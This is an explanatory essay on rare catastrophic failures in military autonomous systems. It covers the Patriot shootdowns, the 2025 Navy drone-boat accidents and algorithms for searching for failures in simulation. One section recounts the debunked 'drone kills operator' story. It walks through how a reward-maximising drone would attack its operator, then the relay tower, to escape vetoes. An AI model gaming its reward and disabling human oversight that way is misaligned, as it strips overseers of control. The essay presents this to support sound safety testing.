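Small fleets are the weakest of the usual reasons why the problem is harder in military use, at least for aircraft. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the US Air Force plans to have at least 500 of the uncrewed jets by 2032 and wants another 500 new drones to succeed its MQ-9s. Cheap drones can be far more numerous. But learning depends on how much the vehicles operate, and 500 jets that spend most of peacetime in hangars will produce little data.

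Secrecy better explains why the problem is harder in military use. American operators of driverless cars have to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, even those with only minor damage. Outsiders can download the reports, so a rival company can look for the same fault in its own cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

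Armed forces often classify such faults because an enemy could exploit a published weakness. Secrecy makes it less likely that an enemy will trigger a known failure on purpose, but more likely that another service or an ally will discover the same failure by accident. The disadvantage is smaller within one service, because a single owner can ground every vehicle and order a fix. Commercial companies keep secrets too. Robotaxi companies publish crashes, but they have little reason to publish their near misses or source code.

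### What armed forces can control

Armed forces also have several advantages over robotaxi companies. They can set an *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which they permit a system to operate, and enforce it with military discipline. A navy can keep an uncrewed ship out of a crowded strait, and an air force can close airspace. Robotaxi companies also choose their cities and roads, but they can't control the people their cars encounter there every day.

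Militaries can also test an uncrewed vehicle to failure on their own ranges, whereas a robotaxi company can't deliberately do that on public roads. This helps a lot with finding failures, provided that the vehicle is cheap and its weapon is inert. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, points out that the failure of an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human life from that of a crewed one, and recommends adapting test safety rules to make testing more efficient.

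Armed forces also have strict habits. They have handled explosives for centuries, and their overseers can insist on long tests. The US Congress required the Navy to run an engine plant for 720 hours without human intervention before its large uncrewed ship could enter formal development. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, reported that a diesel generator had completed the test. This month-long test is demanding, but it covers only machinery. There is no equally simple test of whether a ship's decisions will remain sound for that long.

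Trained operators are an advantage, but autonomy reduces it. Haugh and colleagues note that testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety, and that an autonomous system takes many of the relevant decisions away from operators.

Restrictions may also weaken in a major war, just when the enemy is trying hardest to cause failures. Steckler expects a total war to bring faster reviews and wider acceptance of promising AI tools. A commander who is losing may send a vehicle into conditions its testers ruled out. The case for restriction is therefore strongest in peacetime and in small wars, when a force can still decline to use the system.

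### Drones, air-defence batteries and large ships

Most failures that would be catastrophic in a larger aircraft are tolerable in an expendable drone. Commanders expect losses, and if jamming brings down one drone in 20, they can send more. A shortage of data matters little once a war has begun, because crews use so many drones. The enemy and the pace of change matter a great deal, because a new jammer can defeat every drone with the same software at once. The failure that remains catastrophic is an attack on the wrong people. A small warhead limits the harm from each mistake, but if a force launches 100,000 drones and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making such an attack, it should expect ten such attacks.

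An air-defence battery has nearly all of these problems. It may go years without a real engagement, the enemy can use decoys and choose when to attack, and people can die whether it fires or waits. Friendly aircraft, airliners and missiles may share the sky in combinations that no test range can safely reproduce. The best protection is a narrow operating envelope, such as letting the system fire by itself only at objects with the speed and path of an incoming missile. The claim that rare catastrophic failures are harder to avoid in military use than in commercial use is most convincing for a battery that has to work outside such limits.

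A large uncrewed ship is closer to a commercial vehicle. Its most likely disaster in peacetime is a collision, and ordinary voyages provide relevant evidence about that risk. It can often slow down or stop safely, although not when it is about to drift into a shipping lane. The main difficulty is scarce data, since ships are expensive and every new design starts with a short record. Defense Daily's *Navy Surface Warfare Director Confirms Merging Medium And Large USV* reports that the Navy is merging its planned medium and large uncrewed ships into a single class, which may ease the shortage. In war, an enemy could feed the ship false positions or crowd it with small boats, and its peacetime record would be a much poorer guide. If the Navy gave the ship missiles and let it decide when to fire them, that decision would have all the difficulties of the air-defence battery, even if the ship had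 a good record of avoiding collisions.

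## What have such failures looked like in practice?

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. These shootdowns are unusually well documented because British and American investigators both published summaries. Recent accidents in trials of autonomous boats are much harder to reconstruct. The well-known story of a drone attacking its operator in a simulation is untrue.

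### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to control every step.

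In 2003, Patriot batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait mistook a Royal Air Force Tornado for an anti-radiation missile.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an electronic "friend or foe" query. Its definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. When the Tornado began descending towards its base, at about 18,000 feet, its path fitted the definition.

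The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The aircraft, a Tornado, didn't answer their query. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, but according to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if they had waited.

The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, most likely a failed power supply. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Patriot crew were also newly trained and watching up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal reported.

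The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry listed that fault as one of eight contributory factors. Its explanation is more useful to a tester, because the fault would probably have been harmless if the Patriot system had used a narrower definition of the missile or the crew had waited.

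After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a possible launch. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed.

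Central Command instead found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch. Central Command did not explain what fooled the operators. Hawley, who led the Army's later research into the crews' performance, explains the failure more fully, but the public evidence can't settle which account is right. Testers needed to simulate interference and confusion over the firing mode if Hawley is right, or test how several crews come to share a mistake if Central Command is.

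### Two mistakes in millions of encounters

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered these shootdowns in light of the campaign's scale. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and about 60 Patriot batteries were deployed. The Board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so "even very-low-probability failures" could lead to friendly fire.

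Multiplying the two figures gives about 2.5 million pairings of a sortie with a battery. Many of those pairs were never in range, but some batteries detected the same aircraft repeatedly. Two shootdowns in 2.5 million pairings is a rate of less than one in a million, which ordinary trials could not have measured.

The record looks much worse when measured as a share of engagements. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 targets were friendly. The share was this high because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Even if Patriot had correctly classified 99.99% of friendly sorties, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

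A low average failure rate can also hide conditions in which failure is likely. The chance of shooting down a randomly chosen friendly aircraft was tiny, but it may have been high for an aircraft with no working friend-or-foe equipment descending towards an isolated battery.

### Could a search have found them?

Testers could probably have found the Tornado failure with a search in simulation. They would have connected the classification software to a simulator and varied a friendly aircraft's speed, height, descent and heading, with its friend-or-foe equipment working in some runs and not in others. They would have scored each run by how closely the aircraft matched the definition of a missile. The definition was so broad that random simulation might have been enough to find the failure.

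The testers had to treat the crew as part of the system under test to see the danger. The crew had one minute to decide, and their training encouraged them to trust the computer. The result would have looked less serious if the testers had assumed that an alert crew would catch the error.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders introduced the standby procedure behind the F/A-18 shootdown, so no test before the war could have included it. Once it existed, though, an engineer could have checked it on paper. With two firing modes and two launcher states, there are four combinations to check. When a hostile track is on the screen, only automatic mode with launchers ready fires without a further decision, and the order to make launchers ready put the batteries in that combination.

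The false track was harder to anticipate. A simulator that gives each radar clean data will never produce one, no matter how well an algorithm searches. In Patriot's initial operational test, the testers had only one flight simulator and could examine only one battery at a time, so they could not see how several batteries might interfere with each other or reinforce each other's mistakes.

Parts of the problem were already known. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and reports that similar incidents occurred in operational tests before and after 2003. Hawley has an interest in having been right, but the Board and the British inquiry both support Hawley's central criticism, that the Army trained crews to trust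 the software too much.

The Board recommended more operator control, which may help but still depends on training and working equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025). *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the incident.

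### Drone boats off California

The US Navy had at least three serious problems with autonomous boats in the spring and summer of 2025. None killed anyone, and only the second has a public official explanation.

In May, the Navy was launching about 30 boats when many rejected their inputs and went idle. Crews spent the night towing them in. The boats used Lattice, autonomy software made by the defence company Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a follow-up report, in which four sailors complained of safety violations and misleading guidance from Anduril. They warned of "potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

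On 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a Californian harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy command's preliminary finding that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy command would not say whether a person or a technical fault was responsible. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the accident to a person, but the Navy has not confirmed this.

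In July a Saronic boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a BlackSea Technologies boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Jeans, who broke the story for Reuters in August 2025, had videos of the collision, but the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. One anonymous person with direct knowledge blamed both the June and July accidents on software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software.

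| Accident | Software | People | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: boats go idle | Sailors blamed the configuration | Sailors complained of misleading guidance from the company | Boats rejected their inputs; the reason is unclear |
| June: towed boat accelerates | Anonymous source alleges a failure | Somebody may have sent the command by mistake | Boat received a command that nobody intended |
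| July: two boats collide | A glitch preceded the collision | Anonymous source alleges an error, without details | Same source alleges a breakdown between onboard and external software |

Two of Jeans's sources said that after the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. The pause does not establish that the software caused the accident. The company said it stood behind its product's safety.

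The July collision looks the easiest to find by search. An algorithm could stall one boat at different moments and distances in front of another until they collided. But the simulation would have to include both manufacturers' boats, the external software and realistic message delays. If each company tested its own boat alone, neither would see a fault in the connection between them.

The June accident happened during a tow, outside the mission. A search would have found it only if someone had thought to simulate towing. A structured hazard analysis is probably quicker, because engineers can ask what happens if each command arrives at the wrong time. A switch that disconnects the engine during a tow might have prevented the accident, wherever the command came from.

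The boats may have been working as designed in May when they went idle after receiving inputs they couldn't accept. Going idle is sensible for a single boat in an empty bay, but many idle boats among other vessels at night are a hazard. Testers could look for this problem by feeding the real software faulty or contradictory commands. They would need to use the configuration the Navy took to sea, because a clean laboratory copy might never have rejected any input.

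The same kinds of boat have since gone into wider use. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that BlackSea's model took part in its first live-fire exercise in July 2026. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) describes a rescue by a Saronic boat. No comparable accident in a 2026 drone-boat trial has attracted similar attention, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, since the public did not know about the 2025 collision until Reuters obtained the videos.

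### The simulation that never took place

On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In Hamilton's story, the drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences, but a human operator could forbid a strike, so the drone attacked the operator. When told not to do that, it destroyed the control tower that relayed the operator's orders.

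Within a day of the first reports, the Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation, and Hamilton explained that the story was a thought experiment (Wood, 2023, *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*). The story is therefore not evidence that any military drone has behaved this way.

The reasoning behind the scenario is still sound. Suppose each radar is worth ten points and the operator forbids three strikes out of ten. An obedient drone scores 70, while a drone that first kills the operator can score 100. If the designers subtract 50 points for killing the operator, the drone can still score 100 by destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders. The designers wanted the drone to respect the operator's decisions, but they only rewarded it for destroying radars.

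A failure like this would not be rare. Training pushes the drone towards whatever scores best, so once it discovered the attack on the operator, it would probably repeat it in run after run. Testers would see it without an adversarial search, as long as they had a simulator in which the operator sometimes refuses and the drone can hit the operator or the tower.

Wood's main reply to the alarm was that tests exist to discover unwanted behaviour. If a drone attacked its operator in simulation, it would fail its review and the engineers would have to fix it or abandon it. Wood also warns that punishing developers for every failed test encourages them to hide mistakes. As an example of an undiscovered fault, Wood describes six F-22 fighters whose navigation, fuel and some communications systems crashed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line in 2007. They got home safely. A ground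 test that varied longitude across the date line could have revealed the fault.

This is a good argument for looking hard for failures and not treating each one as a scandal. But it holds only if somebody acts on what the tests reveal, and Patriot's known weaknesses were still there when the war began. It also applies less well to unplanned accidents. After crashes of its Altius drones, Anduril told Reuters that test failures were "natural – and intentional". That is a fair description of engineers pushing a drone past its limits over an empty range, but it would be a poor one of a towed boat throwing someone into a harbour.

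### Failures between the parts

Most parts of the system that shot down the Tornado had passed their checks. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment before take-off. The battery's encrypted query was working, the computer applied the definition it had been given, and the Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement. The danger came from the combination of a broad definition, an aircraft that did not answer the query, a hurried crew and a battery with poor communications.

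Searching the classification software alone would have found only part of this failure. To find the rest, testers would have to vary what the crew knows, how much time they have and which codes they have loaded. Testers would also need a believable model of how people respond, which is much harder to build than a model of a descending aircraft. Exercises with real crews can provide some of this information, but testers can run far fewer exercises than simulations.

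### What the public can learn

The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Central Command took 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18. Even less information is public about the drone-boat accidents. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes the June and July accidents to AI malfunctions, although no official account establishes that.

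Public databases also repeat or introduce errors. The AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft* wrongly describes the Army's Patriot as the Navy's. First official statements can mislead too. In March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* attributed the loss of three American jets to Kuwaiti air defences. Later reporting, described in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, pointed to a piloted Kuwaiti fighter. Anyone who had counted the case as a failure of an automated battery would have to remove it.

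Failure rates are even harder to establish. Anduril said its Altius drones had flown more than 2,000 hours and called the reported crashes isolated examples, but Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* that the Navy's most serious aircraft and vessel accidents reached a ten-year high, but that total alone doesn't show how often autonomous boats fail.

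Publicly known cases are not a fair sample. The Tornado shootdown killed two British airmen, which gave a second government a reason to investigate, and there was dramatic video of the boat collision. If a battery briefly classifies an airliner as a missile and then corrects itself, there is no wreckage, and outsiders will probably never hear of it. Yet a record of such near misses would be one of the best places for a tester to start looking for catastrophic failures.

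## How does a search algorithm find a rare failure?

Imagine that ten independent gusts of wind hit a small drone as it flies along a corridor. Each gust pushes it left or right by a random distance, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The drone fails if the gusts push it more than 12 metres to the right in total.

The total has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16 metres, so a failure lies nearly 3.8 standard deviations from the mean. Random simulation produces a failure about once every 13,500 runs. It is slow because it doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose new ones, even when a run ends 9 metres off course. A search algorithm would follow that run with similar gusts.

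Engineers need to know which failure is the most likely. An algorithm that can choose any gusts could make the drone fail at once with a single gust of 12 metres, but this would tell them very little, because such a gust would practically never occur. For a gust of x metres, the logarithm of the probability density is −x²/2 plus a constant, so each sequence can be scored by half the sum of its squared gusts, and a lower score means a more likely sequence. One gust of 12 metres and nine of zero score 72. Ten gusts of 1.2 metres push the drone just as far but score only 7.2, which makes them about 10²⁸ times as likely. These ten gusts amount to a steady crosswind in which no single gust is unusual.

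*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. For the drone, the single huge gust is one way to fail, the ten moderate gusts are the most likely way, and the probability of failure is 1 in 13,500.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses a simulator to search for a system's most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe the method in full in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. Their institutions included NASA, Stanford and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that developed RAPT.

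The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. The system makes its own decisions as usual, while the search algorithm chooses the disturbances. A run works like this:

1. The algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as the strength of the next gust.
2. The simulator applies it, the system responds, and the simulation moves forward one step.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of that disturbance and a signal showing whether the system has failed.
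4. The run ends if the system has failed or time has run out. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses another disturbance.

The goal is to choose disturbances x₁ to xₙ that maximise

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ), subject to the run ending in failure.

Here p is the probability density of each disturbance in the situation where it occurs. To turn this goal into something an algorithm can learn from, Lee and colleagues give each run a score with three parts:

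- log p(x) for each disturbance, so that unlikely disturbances lower the score
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- a penalty of d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest. The miss distance speeds up the search. Without it, a run that ends 11 metres off course would get no more credit than one that ends 2 metres off course, and the algorithm would have no guidance until it found a failure by chance.

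The bonus has to be large enough that the best-scoring run is a failure. In the drone example, suppose there is no bonus and d is the number of metres by which the drone stays inside the limit. Ten gusts of 1 metre score −5 for likelihood and −2 for staying 2 metres inside the limit, a total of −7. Ten gusts of 1.2 metres cause a failure and score −7.2, so the best-scoring run is a near miss. Any bonus above 0.2 makes the failure score higher. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, get the same effect by heavily penalising every run that doesn't end in failure.

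If a search algorithm finds the most likely failure, that failure's probability is an upper limit on the probability of any other. However, the algorithm can settle on a failure that is only more likely than similar ones, and the limit then may not hold. The limit also applies to each failure separately, so many individually unlikely failures could still add up to a serious risk.

### How the score can change the answer

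Some later studies replaced the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, a simpler measure of how many standard deviations a disturbance is from the average. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used log(1 + distance) as the penalty for each step. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) used the distance itself.

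These look like small changes, but they give different answers for the drone:

| Cost of each gust | Ten gusts of 1.2 metres | One gust of 12 metres | Which has the lower cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared distance (log-likelihood) | 7.2 | 72 | Ten moderate gusts |
| Distance | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| log(1 + distance) | 7.9 | 2.6 | One huge gust |

With the last measure, the algorithm would report the almost impossible gust as the best failure it could find. A tester told that a search found "the most likely failure" should therefore check how the search measured likelihood.

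### Tree search and neural networks

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play the board game Go. The algorithm builds a tree in which each branch is a disturbance it has tried, followed by further branches for what it tried next. At each point in the tree, it chooses the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Q is the average score of the runs that took that branch, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the algorithm has taken that branch, and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches with few visits, which keeps the algorithm from committing to the first promising gust. When the algorithm reaches the end of the known tree, it adds a new point and chooses the remaining disturbances at random. It then uses the final score to update the average for every branch it took.

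Gusts can have any strength, so an algorithm that always tried a new one would never learn which gusts work well. Lee and colleagues limited the number of branches at each point. With their settings, the first point in the tree could have about 320 branches after 2,000 runs.

They also had to test software whose internal state they could not read, because the Federal Aviation Administration had supplied it as a compiled program. So they let the algorithm choose *seeds*, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance in the same situation, so an engineer who has to fix the fault can replay the failure exactly from a list of seeds. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the algorithm can't make a promising gust slightly stronger.

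Deep reinforcement learning lets the search adjust each disturbance to the current situation. A neural network takes in the situation and outputs an average and a spread for the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm updates the network to make high-scoring disturbances more likely.

Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with tree search on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Each algorithm controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensor readings. They report that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but in their figures this is true of only two of the three set-ups, and in the other it needed 43% as many. They had multiplied the average for tree search by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. Without that multiplication, deep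 reinforcement learning needed 16% and 6% as many steps in those two set-ups, and about 43 times as many in the other.

That last set-up was the easiest, because a pedestrian who kept walking would be hit. Training a neural network seems worthwhile only when a failure is hard to reach. The easy set-up also exposed the clearest design fault, which was that the car ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road.

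Each of these searches started from one fixed situation. Testing five levels of each of five starting conditions, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, would require 3,125 separate searches. Koren and Kochenderfer instead trained one network on starting conditions drawn at random from a continuous range. The network took the starting conditions as input and kept a memory of its earlier disturbances, so it didn't need access to the simulator's internal state. This approach would suit the underwater vehicle, whose missions can begin with many arrangements of obstacles.

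### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, then being developed as the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used on airliners. ACAS X warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their current vertical rate. Neither system is military, and neither is fully autonomous because pilots carry out the instructions. But ACAS X was already very safe, which made it a demanding test of the search method.

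Failure meant a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions came from a statistical model based on radar records of American airspace. The algorithm controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. Once ACAS X gave an instruction, the pilots obeyed it after five seconds, or three if it changed an earlier instruction. The algorithm could still make them turn or change speed while they obeyed.

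The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The algorithm chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause near-collisions, so these figures are not failure rates for ACAS X. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either no near-collision was possible or the algorithm failed to find one, and the results don't show which. When Lee and colleagues gave random simulation the same computing time on the same laptop, it found no near-collisions.

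Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond. The pilot then began climbing straight towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but too little time remained for the pilot to respond. Other failures involved fast turns combined with fast descents, or pilots who first flew the opposite way to their instructions. Most had several contributing causes.

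The most important three-aircraft failure came from the way the aircraft coordinated. They exchanged messages in pairs to decide which would climb and which would descend. If one aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, it would normally stay level and let them fly around it. In the failure, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they came together without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the search found it without guidance on where to look.

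The results also depended on what the simulator left out. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it gives any instruction. The simulator did not model the effect of those warnings, so Lee and colleagues concluded that some of the sudden manoeuvres in the simulations were even less likely than their model predicted. The simulated sensors also had no noise and the simulated pilots always obeyed eventually, so the search could not find a failure caused by a bad altitude reading or a pilot who ignored an instruction.

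### Comparing two versions

A new version of a system may be safer on average but worse in a few situations. To find these, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with the new system and one with the old, and gave both the same seeds. The algorithm scored well if the new system failed and the old one did not, and it still scored higher for likelier disturbances. The same seed produced the same disturbances in both simulators until the two systems behaved differently, after which the disturbances could differ too.

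They first searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, keeping the ten best runs from each. This produced 28 near-collisions from only 10 of the starting situations. When they searched for cases in which only TCAS failed, they found 39 near-collisions from 22 starting situations. The number of starting situations is the fairer comparison, because runs from the same start may be almost identical. These counts are not failure rates, but they are consistent with random simulation, which also favours ACAS X. In one set of about six million simulated encounters, the risk of a near-collision was 20% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS.

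The individual cases are more useful to a designer than the totals. ACAS X tends to warn later than TCAS, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts. But in several of the cases the search found, one aircraft was climbing or descending very fast and the later warning left too little time. In a case where TCAS did worse, it told two pilots to change altitude just as their paths crossed, then reversed the instructions. Because the pilots were slow to respond, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times and came too close on the third. ACAS X gave its instructions slightly earlier, kept to them and avoided the problem.

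This kind of comparison should be especially useful for military software that changes often. An air force updating an uncrewed jet's autonomy software could search for missions that the old version completes safely and the new one does not. The main limitation is that the search ignores faults the two versions share, so a search that finds nothing can show only that the update caused no new failures in the conditions tested.

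### Searching by safety margin

Another family of methods searches for failures without considering how likely they are. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language, and a program calculates the *margin* by which each run meets it. The margin is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if the run breaks it. The search algorithm then looks for conditions that reduce the margin below zero, a process called *falsification*.

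Suppose an underwater vehicle must always stay at least 50 metres from a no-go area. The margin for an "always" rule is its smallest value over the whole run, so if the vehicle's closest approach is 80 metres, the margin is 30. Suppose the vehicle must also pass within 20 metres of a recovery point at some time during the run. The margin for this rule is its largest value over the run, so a closest pass of 15 metres gives a margin of 5. The vehicle must obey both rules, so the overall margin is the smaller of the two, 5, and the algorithm will focus on finding runs in which the vehicle misses its recovery point.

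Rules can be precise enough to include deadlines. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives the example of a rule that a car's perception software should correctly classify another road user within one second after that road user becomes visible to the laser sensor.

The adversarial testing work that the Department of Defense guidebook recommends uses margins. In this work, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, 2018) tested a simulated car on a one-way street with parked cars and a pedestrian who walked out between them. A neural network detected objects in the car's camera images. The testers could change 16 things, including the colours of the cars and the pedestrian's clothes, whether there was fog, and the pedestrian's speed.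 Even with only a few levels for each, there were about 31 billion combinations.

The search began with combinatorial testing, using 47 simulations to cover every combination of settings for any two parameters. It then took the most promising cases and varied the car's starting position, the position of one other vehicle and the pedestrian's speed, using *simulated annealing*. This algorithm makes a small random change and keeps it if the result improves. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that makes the result worse, but it does so less often as the search goes on.

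In one initial simulation, the car failed to detect a white vehicle ahead but steered around it. The algorithm kept the colours and other fixed features of that scene and adjusted the positions and speed until the same kind of detection error led to a crash.

Crashes were easy to find in this set-up because the car's control software was simple. Tuncali and colleagues therefore looked for *glancing* cases, in which the car barely hits or barely avoids something. These cases are close to a performance boundary, and a small improvement is more likely to prevent them than high-speed crashes. Over 20 trials of 200 simulations each, combinatorial testing followed by simulated annealing came closest to the boundary on average. Combinatorial testing followed by random changes came second, and random testing came last.

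A margin doesn't account for how likely a failure is. If the algorithm can choose any gust up to 3 metres in the drone example, the smallest margin comes from ten gusts of 3 metres, which push the drone 18 metres past the limit. These are about 10¹⁶ times less likely than ten gusts of 1.2 metres, which just reach the limit. Testers can instead look for cases that just reach the limit, but four gusts of 3 metres also do this, and testers can't tell from the margin that they are much less likely than ten gusts of 1.2 metres.

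A margin-based search has an advantage when nobody can assign sensible probabilities, as with an enemy's choice of decoys. It needs only limits on what the enemy can do, whereas adaptive stress testing would need a made-up distribution, which could steer it away from an effective attack by rating that attack as unlikely. Testers can measure wind, waves and sensor noise, so for those conditions the most likely failure, which adaptive stress testing looks for, is usually the more useful result.

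*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) describes a third option, tested on a simulated motorway where the surrounding cars chose between actions such as braking and changing lane. People labelled situations as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict their labels. The search algorithm then earned a reward for creating situations that the network rated as dangerous. In one of two set-ups, the tested car broke a set of safe-driving rules for a median of 32% of the time, compared with 21% when the search was guided by the distance to the car ahead. Experienced operators could label military situations in the same way. However, this steers the search towards dangers that people already recognise, and the main reason for running a search is often to find unfamiliar ones.

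### Unavoidable failures and repeated failures

A search algorithm that controls the tested system's surroundings can often cause a failure that no system could have prevented. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the ordinary method kept producing collisions in which a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. Preferring likely disturbances reduces this problem but does not remove it.

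They addressed this by counting only failures for which the car was partly to blame. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that defines safe distances and how a driver must respond when something comes too close. A collision counted only if the car had broken these rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In the collisions the revised search found, the car had usually behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead, a failure that engineers could address.

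This remedy requires an agreed definition of proper behaviour, which exists at least roughly for road traffic but not for a drone evading a missile. Many military tests also shouldn't exclude failures just because the system wasn't to blame. If an enemy can reliably make an uncrewed aircraft crash, a commander needs to know, even if no software could have saved it. The commander might keep it away from that enemy or send a different aircraft. Developers looking for faults to fix can reasonably leave such cases out, provided somebody else receives them.

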